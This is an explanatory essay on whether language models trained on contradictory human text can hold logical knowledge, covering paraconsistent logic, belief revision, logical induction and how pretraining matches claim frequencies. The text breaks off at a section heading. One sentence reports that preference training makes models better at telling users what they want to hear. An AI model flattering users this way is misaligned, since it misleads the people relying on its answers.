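# Can a language model trained on contradictory human text know more than what people prefer to say?

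## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on a large share of what people have published and then correct its answers. The people who wrote that text disagreed about many things, including the shape of the earth, and wrote only what they chose to write. Can a model trained this way have logical knowledge, meaning knowledge of what follows from what, or does it only have a detailed record of what people prefer to say?

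### The sceptical argument

The argument for the second answer has four premises and a conclusion. It uses the term "knowledge base", which strictly means a stored set of statements that someone treats as true. People also use it loosely for whatever a language model has absorbed in training.

1. A language model learns only from text that people wrote and from ratings that people gave.
2. The text and the ratings record what people chose to say or to approve.
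3. Those records contradict one another.
4. A contradictory knowledge base supports any conclusion whatever.
5. So what the model has is human preference, and not logical knowledge.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward), states the opening premises of this argument in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton argues that language models mimic people and have no ground truth to learn from, because nothing in their set-up defines the right thing to say. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise the worry about contradiction as an objection. A model is meant to capture its training text, and the text is incoherent, so a model that captures it well should end up with incoherent beliefs. People are in a better position, on this account, because they learn from a world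 that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts. Hofweber and colleagues go on to argue that later training can meet this objection.

Different evidence bears on each premise. Whether people are a model's only teachers depends on training that uses mechanical checks, especially proof checkers, small programs that accept a formal proof only if every step follows a fixed rule. Studies that compare a model's accuracy with that of its sources, and studies of what raters reward, can help show whether text and ratings carry anything beyond what people choose to say and what they approve of. Hardly anyone disputes that the texts conflict, but what training does with the conflict is still open, as is whether anyone can find and remove the contradictions. The claim that a contradiction supports everything holds in classical logic but fails in some rival systems. Measurements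 of how consistent current models are and searches for a marker of truth inside them bear on the conclusion, as does a philosophical dispute over whether anyone can judge logic and facts apart from human values.

The argument also has a gap. A knowledge base from which everything follows would favour no answer over any other, whereas a record of preferences favours some answers heavily. To get from premise 4 to the conclusion, the sceptic has to add that popularity determines the model's answer when logic cannot. That may be true, but it is a claim about how training works, and only experiments can settle it.

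### Preference and logical knowledge

"Human preference" can mean what people often assert. The worry is then that a model repeats whatever its training text repeats, so that if most pages say people use a tenth of their brains, the model will too. It can also mean what raters approve. Raters see a few answers and may judge them by whatever stands out. Mitchell, in a dissertation on training methods, warns that annotators often prefer a more eloquent answer to a more factual one, which pushes models towards rhetoric. In a much wider sense, preference covers the values that guide what people study and write. Mathematicians have written a great deal about prime numbers because primes interest them, but their interest doesn't make it true that there are infinitely many primes.

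"Logical knowledge" can also mean several things. The most modest is the ability to follow a rule of inference, such as writing "the match is off" when given "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining". A harder ability is working out what follows from premises without being told which rules to use or how many steps to take, even when the conclusion may be absurd. For example, "all whales are fish" and "all fish have feathers" together imply that all whales have feathers. Someone who rejects this inference because the conclusion is absurd has confused whether an argument is valid with whether its conclusion is true. Logical knowledge can also mean knowing statements that somebody has proved. Many people know Fermat's Last Theorem in this sense without having read any of the proof.

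A sceptic could be right about one pairing of these senses and wrong about another. A model may well have learned Fermat's Last Theorem because thousands of pages state it. But if a model correctly judges premises that nobody had put together before, frequent assertion is a much poorer explanation.

### How a model learns

Pretraining comes first and supplies most of what a model absorbs about the world. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, developers feed the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a piece of text, roughly a word). The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable next time. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. This process doesn't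 directly depend on whether the text is true. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that a model uses the same operation to complete a sentence about the first person on the Moon and one about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, although only the first concerns the real world.

In preference training, which comes next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and then rates answers in place of people. Developers call the standard version reinforcement learning from human feedback. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear. Raters can also reward truthfulness, and Hofweber and colleagues give this considerable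 weight, but they concede that raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

In training on checkable answers, a mechanical test determines the reward. The model writes a program and a computer runs it, or it writes a formal proof and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* cites the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrating that reinforcement learning with a simple reward signal is enough to teach complex reasoning. Premise 1 covers only text and ratings, so it leaves this stage out. People still pick the problems and write the tests, but no one's opinion of a particular answer changes whether it passes. Even Sutton makes an exception for mathematics, telling Patel that a model there can have the goal of finding the proof.

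### Consistency, coherence, accuracy and truth

A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true together. "All whales are fish", "all fish have feathers" and "all whales have feathers" make a consistent set, though every one of them is false. Adding the true statement "some whales have no feathers" makes the set inconsistent, even though it raises the set's accuracy, meaning the share of its statements that are true, from zero to a quarter. Checking the set's accuracy requires knowing what whales are like, but a person who has never heard of whales could check its consistency, which depends only on how the statements relate to each other.

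Coherence is the counterpart of consistency for probabilities. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. (Philosophers often call consistency "logical coherence".) Giving 90% to "whales are fish" and 10% to its denial is coherent, but giving them 90% and 60% is not, because the two must add up to 100%. Probabilities can also be more or less accurate. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, in the form Herrmann and Levinstein use, awards 1 − (1 − x)² for giving probability x to a statement that turns out true, and 1 − x² if it turns out false. Two people can both be coherent even if one is 90% sure that whales are fish, which earns 0.19 on that statement, and the other is 10% sure, which earns 0.99.

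This makes coherence convenient to test. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but we can still check whether a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" sum to one. However, Herrmann and Levinstein note that properties other than truth also pass such tests, such as "most Westerners believe this sentence". A model that had absorbed only popular opinion might therefore look quite coherent.

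### What it means for a model to believe something

In *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, a LessWrong post from August 2020, skybrian (2020) asked what GPT-3 believes. OpenAI had recently released the model, which had been pretrained but not trained further. The answer was that it believes nothing, or else everything, much as a library does. A library can hold two books that contradict each other because it only stores them, but GPT-3 has to produce one continuation at a time, and skybrian guessed that the choice depends on frequency and style. A prompt written like a school science book would get a round earth, and one written like a flat-earth rant would get a flat one. If two versions of "Jabberwocky" were equally common online, the model would pick between them at random. Readers would not accept an encyclopedia that showed one version of an article 40% of the time and a conflicting version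 the other 60%.

Commenters replied that people, too, contradict themselves without noticing and deny it when someone points it out, yet still count as having beliefs. skybrian responded that people notice contradictions fairly often and then ask what the other person meant, whereas GPT-3 had no built-in tendency to notice or resolve them.

Shanahan draws a similar comparison with an encyclopedia, but for a different reason. An encyclopedia contains the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but only figuratively does it believe this. Shanahan thinks the same is true of a bare language model, because it cannot check its words against the world or against other speakers. This objection would apply even if the training text contained no contradictions.

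Hofweber and colleagues base their argument on what belief is for. A false belief is defective because it is false, while there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained are judged by whether they help to predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world could do that perfectly well. They conclude that such models do not generally have beliefs, but that models later trained for truthfulness might. Herrmann and Levinstein think this kind of reasoning confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth as a by-product, at least in some domains. For them, a state inside a model is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and useful to the model in producing its output. The two groups disagree about whether a state's purpose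 or its present role makes it a belief, which no experiment on a model's answers will settle.

A third position, interpretationism, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this position to argue against the library view, which they call bibliotechnism. They first defend that view at length, showing how even a new sentence from a model can get its meaning from the human text behind it, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. But models also invent new names for new things, and the training text contains no earlier use of those names to give them meaning. Beliefs and intentions would explain such cases more simply. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reach a tentative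 verdict, which depends crucially on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them.

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way round the dispute in his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to models, meaning states that an observer can interpret as beliefs from the model's behaviour, whether or not they are real beliefs. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could also count as having quasi-desires, yet the difference between it and a modern model does not feel like one of degree. The objection is fair as a point about minds, but the sceptical argument concerns what a model's answers depend on, and quasi-beliefs are enough for that. In this sense, a model believes a statement if it treats the statement as true across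 questions and contexts, and its degree of belief is the probability it gives that statement.

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure that probability in a model. The method is to ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all replies that assent (a) and all that dissent (d), and calculate a / (a + d). If assent gets 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive replies the remaining 0.2, the degree of belief is 0.75. This assumes that the model does not lie.

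A single question says nothing about stability, however. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put sixteen questions to each of nine models about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet. From some of the answers the researchers inferred one number per case, z, as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For yes-or-no decisions the rule was

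logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β greater than zero,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The positive β means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, which stops the formula from fitting just any pattern of behaviour. For the most capable models the predictions ranked cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. This is the best support so far for saying that stable answers earn the word "belief", and it suggests that the library comparison fitted the models of 2020 better than it fits current ones.

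It remains unclear whether the number describes a belief of the model or of the particular conversation. When Smolin and Wilder let two of the models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities was associated with differences in the reasoning the model wrote each time. The belief seems to belong partly to the model and partly to the conversation, though Chalmers would assign it to the conversation.

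The sixteen questions also each concerned one event at a time, so a model could pass the questions about every event and still hold beliefs that contradict one another. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the strength of an individual belief from its stability within a wider system of beliefs. Logical knowledge needs the wider system because it involves knowing which other statements follow from a given statement.

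## What can be inferred from a contradictory set of statements

### Deriving anything from a contradiction

Premise 4 of the sceptical argument is that a contradictory knowledge base supports any conclusion. This is a theorem of classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics. For a short proof, let p be "the parcel came on Monday" and let q be an unrelated statement, such as "there are fish on the Moon".

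1. p and not p. (This is the contradiction.)
2. p. (From line 1, since "and" implies each of its parts.)
3. p or q. (From line 2, since "or" needs only one true part.)
4. Not p. (From line 1 again.)
5. q. (From lines 3 and 4: at least one of p and q is true, and it isn't p.)

The proof works for any statement q, so the same five lines also prove that there are no fish on the Moon. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

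According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted the principle. William of Soissons found the proof in the twelfth century, and the principle became standard only when mathematicians took over logic in the late nineteenth century. Its defenders say that an argument is valid if no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. No situation makes "p and not p" true, so there is no counterexample. Some medieval logicians also required the meaning of the premises to contain the meaning of the conclusion, and a statement about a parcel contains nothing about fish. In the late fifteenth century, a school in Cologne rejected the step to line 5, as many modern critics do.

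### Why the proof does not settle the case of a language model

Explosion concerns what follows from a set of statements. It would ruin a machine that stored contradictory sentences, derived all their consequences and treated every one as true. Theorists of belief often work with such sets, which are "closed" under deduction, meaning that they contain everything that follows from them. Gärdenfors (1992) points out in *Belief Revision* that the only inconsistent closed set is the set of all sentences.

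When a language model continues a prompt, it doesn't derive all the consequences of everything it has absorbed. It may affirm p in one conversation and deny it in another without ever inferring from the contradiction that there are fish on the Moon. People are similar. The philosopher Isaac Levi described a logically closed set of beliefs as what someone is committed to believing, which is far more than what they do believe. In classical logic, someone with contradictory beliefs is committed to every claim, including the one about fish, but they don't actually believe them all.

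Scientists have even worked productively with contradictory theories. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy. The model also relies on Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron must radiate. Physicists drew many conclusions from the model, but they did not infer every possible statement from the contradiction.

So premise 4 doesn't show that a model trained on contradictory text must accept everything. The sceptic can still ask whether a reasoner that stops before line 5 is following a rule or just stopping where it's convenient. Logicians have worked out several rules it could follow.

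### Keeping a contradiction local

A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not imply every statement. Someone can use such a logic without thinking that a contradiction could be true.

The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski developed an early system of this kind in 1948, and it suits text by many authors. In his system, a statement holds in a discussion if at least one participant asserts it. Each participant may be consistent while disagreeing with the others. If one says that the parcel came on Monday and another says that it didn't, both statements hold, but nobody has asserted the two together. The proof of explosion then fails, because line 5 combines one person's "p or q" with another person's "not p". Explosion still occurs if a single participant asserts "p and not p".

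The American logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that receives information from several people and must answer questions even if they conflict. In *How a Computer Should Think* he recommended a four-valued logic for some such purposes. The computer records whether anyone has asserted a statement and, separately, whether anyone has denied it. This gives four possible values: true only, false only, both, and neither. Compound statements follow simple rules:

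- "Not p" has support if someone has denied p.
- "p or q" has support if p has support or q does.
- "p and q" has support if both do.

Suppose p is "the parcel came on Monday" and has the value both, while q is "there are fish on the Moon" and has the value neither. Then "p or q" has support because p does, and "not p" also has support, but q has none. The contradiction about the parcel therefore does not let us infer that there are fish on the Moon.

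The drawback is that the computer can no longer infer q from "p or q" and "not p", which people do all the time. For example, if the keys are in the kitchen or the hall, and they aren't in the kitchen, people conclude that they're in the hall. The Belgian logician Diderik Batens began developing "adaptive" logics to reduce this limitation. They allow the inference by default and withdraw a conclusion only if it turns out to rest on a statement involved in a contradiction.

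In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a version of Belnap's computer that uses a language model as its source of information. They asked the model to verify a claim and, in a separate prompt, to refute it. They tested six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 families, all much weaker than current ones, on 800 question-and-answer pairs from two sets. The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims. With one style of prompt, the rate on one set was 59% for the GPT models and about 20% for the Claude models. The models gave definite verdicts on more than half of the claims. For the larger models, these verdicts scored 0.70 and 0.74 on the two sets, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 and 0.66 when the researchers asked directly whether each claim was true. Some of that gain may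 come from leaving out the harder claims.

Allen and colleagues then gave their system 228 statements about medicines, along with general rules that produced 712 more. The language model's verdicts contradicted 92 of these results. The conflicts included the claims that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. A classical reasoner that accepted both the rules and the verdicts would have had to accept every statement. This system marked the 92 conflicts and kept the rest of its conclusions. It did so partly by storing the model's first verdict on each claim and reusing it, so the stability of its beliefs came from the storage rather than the model.

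### Maximal consistent subsets

Another approach keeps classical logic but applies it only to consistent parts of the base. Suppose an office has collected these statements:

1. The parcel came on Monday.
2. The parcel came on Tuesday.
3. The parcel did not come on both days.
4. If the parcel came on Monday or Tuesday, Sam signed for it.
5. The parcel was for Priya.

Statements 1, 2 and 3 can't all be true, but any two of them can be true together. A maximal consistent subset of the base is a consistent set of its statements that would become inconsistent if any other statement from the base were added. This base has three such subsets, each leaving out one of statements 1, 2 and 3.

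| Statements kept | Statement dropped | When the parcel came | Who signed | Who it was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | Both days | Sam | Priya |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Monday only | Sam | Priya |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | Tuesday only | Sam | Priya |

In *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, Rescher and Manor (1970) call a statement an inevitable consequence of a contradictory set if it follows from every maximal consistent subset. Here the inevitable consequences include that the parcel was for Priya, that it came on Monday or Tuesday, and that Sam signed for it. Sam's signature isn't in the original set, but the office can infer it whichever day is right. The office still can't infer unrelated claims from the contradiction.

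A weak consequence follows from at least one subset. Both "the parcel came on Tuesday" and "the parcel did not come on Tuesday" are weak consequences. Rescher and Manor conclude that there are too many weak consequences to serve as the content of the base, since they can contradict each other, and too few inevitable ones. A majority vote among the subsets does not help here either, because statements 1, 2 and 3 each appear in two of the three subsets, so the vote would accept all three and the contradiction would remain.

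The results also depend on how the information is divided into statements. If the office had written "the parcel for Priya came on Monday" as a single entry in place of 1 and 5, the subset that drops this entry would contain nothing about Priya, and "the parcel was for Priya" would no longer be inevitable. Ordinary prose has no standard division into statements, so the method is difficult to apply to training text. The number of subsets can also grow very quickly. Twenty separate disagreements, each between one statement and its denial, produce more than a million subsets.

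Rescher and Manor themselves propose preferring some subsets to others and accepting what follows from every preferred subset. If the office is sure the parcel came only once, it can set aside the first row of the table and conclude that the parcel came on exactly one of the two days. If it also trusts the courier's log, which gives Monday, over a colleague's memory, which gives Tuesday, only the second row is left.

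Later work made such preferences more systematic. *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, by Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues, studies methods that assign priorities to the statements. One method compares subsets by their higher-priority statements first and uses lower priorities only to break ties. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) ranks statements by reliability, but the reasoner assumes they are consistent and consults the ranking only after deriving a contradiction.

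### Deciding what to give up

These methods leave the contradictory base as it is, while the theory of belief revision deals with how to change it. Gärdenfors gives the example of a database with four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black.

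At least one of the four statements must be dropped, but logic doesn't determine which. Someone who drops "all European swans are white" must still decide how much of it to keep. They could keep "all European swans except this one are white", or the weaker "all European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white". Both follow from the original rule and are consistent with the bird being black.

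*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) presents the standard theory of belief revision. Its central operation, contraction, removes a statement p from a logically closed set of beliefs. The reasoner finds all the largest subsets that don't imply p, selects the best of them, and keeps only what the selected subsets have in common. To accept new information, the reasoner first removes the denial of it and then adds the information. The reasoner must give up as little as possible, but the theory doesn't specify which subsets are best.

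Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by "entrenchment", meaning how useful they are in inquiry and decision-making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that, on this view, a law of nature should usually outrank a single observation because it explains more. That seems reasonable for physics, but it can't be an absolute rule, because in the swan example the general law is the obvious belief to drop.

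Two of the theory's requirements are controversial. One is that new information always overrides conflicting beliefs, which would be a poor policy for reading unreliable text, such as much of the internet. The other is that if someone gives up a belief and later takes it back, everything they lost with it must return. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she had a child. The requirement would restore the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel.

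Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems, introduced in 1979, avoid this mistake by storing each conclusion with its justifications. When such a system reaches a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to their assumptions, withdraws one of those assumptions, and then withdraws every conclusion left without support. If the office's program withdrew "the parcel came on Monday", it would keep the conclusion that Sam signed for the parcel, because the Tuesday statement also supports it.

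Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that produce it, and keeps a list of the sets that lead to a contradiction. "Sam signed" would get the labels {1, 4} and {2, 4}, and {1, 2, 3} would go on the list. The program can then derive what follows under any consistent choice of assumptions, without having to commit to one.

Gärdenfors distinguishes systems that track the justifications for beliefs from theories, like his own, that look only at how beliefs fit together. He reports Doyle's reply that this distinction is exaggerated. The difference matters for a language model because pretraining keeps no separate record of which text supported which statement.

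But even perfect records wouldn't show which assumption to withdraw. Every method that picks one side of a conflict needs a ranking, such as one based on reliability, importance or entrenchment, and logic alone can't supply it. Nor can logic supply the weights used by methods that repair a model's answers by weighting each one.

This leaves room for the sceptic's added assumption that popularity determines a model's answer when logic cannot. But statements can also be ranked by their source's record of being right, by a measurement, or by a mechanical test. Looking in the trap, for example, doesn't depend on what people prefer to say. Some conclusions, such as Sam's signature, need no ranking at all.

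### Why full consistency is out of reach

A reasoner can repair only the contradictions it finds, and finding them can be extremely hard. If the statements are built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not", the obvious way to test whether they are consistent is to try every combination of true and false for the simple statements until one makes the whole set true. Ten simple statements have 1,024 combinations, but three hundred have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

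There are much better methods, and computers routinely solve large practical cases. But Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling and packing problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

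Checking consistency is harder in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always decide whether a statement follows from others, so none can always decide whether a set of statements is consistent. A program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there isn't, it may run forever, and no general method can tell whether it will eventually find one. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes this as a practical reason for paraconsistent logic, since no clean-up can guarantee that a large database is free of hidden contradictions.

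These limits apply to both people and computers. A single inconsistency doesn't show that a reasoner has no logical knowledge, since probably every mathematician holds some inconsistent beliefs.

Sometimes a reasoner seems right to be inconsistent. An example is the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author writes a careful book and believes every claim in it. The author also knows that long books contain mistakes, and so writes in the preface that at least one of the claims is false. These beliefs can't all be true, but each is reasonable, and dropping any of them would make the author less informed or less honest.

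Treating beliefs as probabilities removes much of the puzzle. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and the author is 99% sure of each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the author should be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. These probabilities are coherent, and the contradiction appears only when someone converts them into yes-or-no beliefs. A researcher who asks yes-or-no questions could therefore get contradictory answers from a language model whose probabilities are coherent.

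The preface also causes trouble for maximal consistent subsets. The 300 claims and the preface form 301 statements, and leaving out any one of them makes the rest consistent. Adding the preface therefore means that no claim in the book appears in every subset, so none is an inevitable consequence. Every subset does imply that the book contains at most one mistake, but on the author's own probabilities, the chance of that is only about 20%.

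### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematics, though everyone who does mathematics is normally unsure about some of it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the digits of π. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A reasoner that strictly obeys the laws of probability must therefore be as sure of this digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated the digit.

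Garrabrant and colleagues replace this standard with one that a computer can meet. They picture the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. Meanwhile a slow process proves theorems one after another. If the market went on selling shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader could buy one every day and, once the proof had arrived, gain 50 cents a day forever. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. (An efficient strategy is one whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

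Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" can be proved, but neither A nor B can be proved on its own. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, a trader can buy both for 50 cents and be certain of getting back at least $1. To prevent traders from doing this repeatedly, the prices must eventually reflect the logical relation between A and B.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard, and that its probabilities become fully coherent as time goes to infinity. They also prove that it learns patterns well before they can be proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. The inductor will learn to assign high probability to the output being one of these numbers for later inputs, long before anyone could finish running the program on them. And if the digits of π are as hard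 to predict as they look, it will assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being 7. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

This answers the sceptical argument in part by showing that logical knowledge can come in degrees and exist alongside some incoherence. Proofs correct a logical inductor's prices, and what people like to say has no effect on them (leaving aside whether the laws of logic are themselves conventions). But the result shows only that such a reasoner can exist, and it doesn't describe any language model. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". No program can calculate how long to wait before the price of a provable statement gets close to $1. If one could, anyone could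 find out whether a statement had a proof by waiting that long and checking the price, which would contradict Church and Turing's result.

"Logical Induction" assumes in its coherence results that the theorems come from a consistent theory. A logical inductor has limited computing time, but none of the statements it receives are false, whereas a language model has to learn from sources that contradict one another.

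## How training combines texts that disagree

### Matching frequencies

In pretraining, the model's penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%.

Suppose that 70% of the texts about a certain parcel continue "The parcel came on" with "Monday" and 30% with "Tuesday". If the model gives "Monday" a probability of p and "Tuesday" the rest, its average penalty is

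−0.7 · ln p − 0.3 · ln(1 − p).

The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives Monday a probability of p = 0.7, which is the share of texts that have "Monday". Giving each day 50% raises the loss to 0.69. Giving Monday 99% raises it to 1.39, because the loss is then large whenever a text has "Tuesday". The model therefore minimizes its loss by matching how often each claim appears, whichever day is right.

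Real networks only approximate this ideal. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses the last layer of a language model in the simple case where k different tokens are equally likely to come next. Such a case takes up roughly k times as much of the network's capacity as one with a single possible continuation, and it takes longer to learn. Each training example also contains only one continuation, so the model's probabilities keep fluctuating around the true shares. A model should therefore learn the shares less accurately where texts disagree than where they agree.

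Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested frequency matching directly by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a mistake produced by a false rule that applied to every problem of its type. Pure frequency matching would give the correct solution 50% of the probability that the two solutions share. The models gave it between 46.7% and 49.3%, counting only pairs of equal length. (One false rule of a different design did less well, as did random mistakes in the largest of these models, which bears on whether a model can become more accurate than its sources.)

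Training on ordinary prose gives a similar result. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) further trained four existing models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the training data included two biographies that named different universities or employers. Each model gave the two answers nearly equal probability, such as 43% and 41% for GPT-2 XL. Models trained on only one of the biographies gave its answer a probability of 60% to 66%.

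The training also didn't blend the two answers or erase one of them. Pham and colleagues worded each question in five ways. With GPT-2 XL, each answer ranked first under at least one wording for about half of the people. With the other models, this was true for about two thirds.

### How context selects a claim

When texts disagree, a model learns how often each claim appears in a given context. It therefore lowers its training penalty by identifying which kind of text it is continuing, such as a science book or a flat-earth rant.

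In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on a toy encyclopedia that contradicted itself, and most of the new articles the network wrote kept to one consistent point of view. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 training articles had one author and listed ten statements without naming the author. About 31% of the network's articles fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third.

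The network had also learned to recognise the type of author. Five tokens into an article, a simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

Andreas describes a similar result with real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, whose writers disagree about whether products are any good. The training data did not include the star ratings, yet the activity of one artificial neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

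Andreas concludes that we have no reason to expect a model trained on authors who contradict each other to have its own belief about a disputed statement. The beliefs belong to the authors it imitates. Hofweber and colleagues likewise hold that a model that has only been pretrained does not have to be logically coherent. On either view, contradictions between contexts count as a failure only once people want the model to answer questions in its own right.

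### Consistent authors, inconsistent majority

If the context gives no clue about the author, frequency matching can produce contradictions that appear in none of the texts. Suppose three authors write equally often about the heights of three people, A, B and C.

| Author | Order, tallest first | A taller than B? | B taller than C? | C taller than A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
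| 2 | B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share saying yes | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each author's ranking is consistent, but the majority rankings can't all be right: two thirds of authors put A above B, two thirds put B above C, and two thirds put C above A.

This is a majority inconsistency, better known as the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the modern discussion to a 1986 article on courts by Kornhauser and Sager, with precursors as early as 1922. In the usual example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge accepts both points, the second accepts only the contract, and the third only the breach. Most of the judges therefore find that there was a contract, and most find that there was a breach, but two of the three hold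 that the defendant isn't liable.

This takes at least three statements that conflict only when all of them are combined. A dispute between p and not p can't cause it, because two opposite claims can't both have a majority. Averaging numbers can cause the same problem, as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out for estimates linked by a formula. Suppose one expert thinks a country has 2 million workers who produce $50,000 each, and another thinks it has 4 million who produce $100,000 each. Their estimates of total output are $100 billion and $400 billion, which average $250 billion. But the average workforce times the average output per worker is $225 billion.

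Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, measure how badly a set of degrees of belief violates such a constraint. Take three statements that can't all be true and call the degrees of belief in them x₁, x₂ and x₃, from lowest to highest. The second and third statements together imply that the first is false. The measure treats two statements joined by "and" as being as credible as the weaker of them, here x₂, so the denial of the first statement should get at least x₂ as well. The degree of violation is therefore

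x₁ + x₂ − 1,

if that is above zero. For the three authors it is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. The worst possible score is 1, for someone completely certain of all three statements.

This rule, which comes from fuzzy logic, is stricter than the laws of probability. If we pick one of the three authors at random, the chance that this author puts A above B is 2/3, and the same is true of the other two claims, so the three numbers are coherent. Only author 1 puts both A above B and B above C, so the probability of both is 1/3, not the 2/3 that the measure uses. Vote shares are always coherent when every author has a complete and consistent view. As in the preface paradox, converting the probabilities into yes-or-no answers creates the contradiction.

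A model makes that conversion whenever it answers a question. If it gives the most probable answer to each of the three questions in separate conversations, it will contradict itself every time. If it instead picks each answer at random in proportion to the shares, it will say yes to all three with probability 8/27 and no to all three with probability 1/27, so it will contradict itself one time in three. A perfect predictor would avoid this within a single text. Once it had written that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, only author 1 would match the text, and it would then say that A is taller than C.

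### Betz and Richardson's simulated authors

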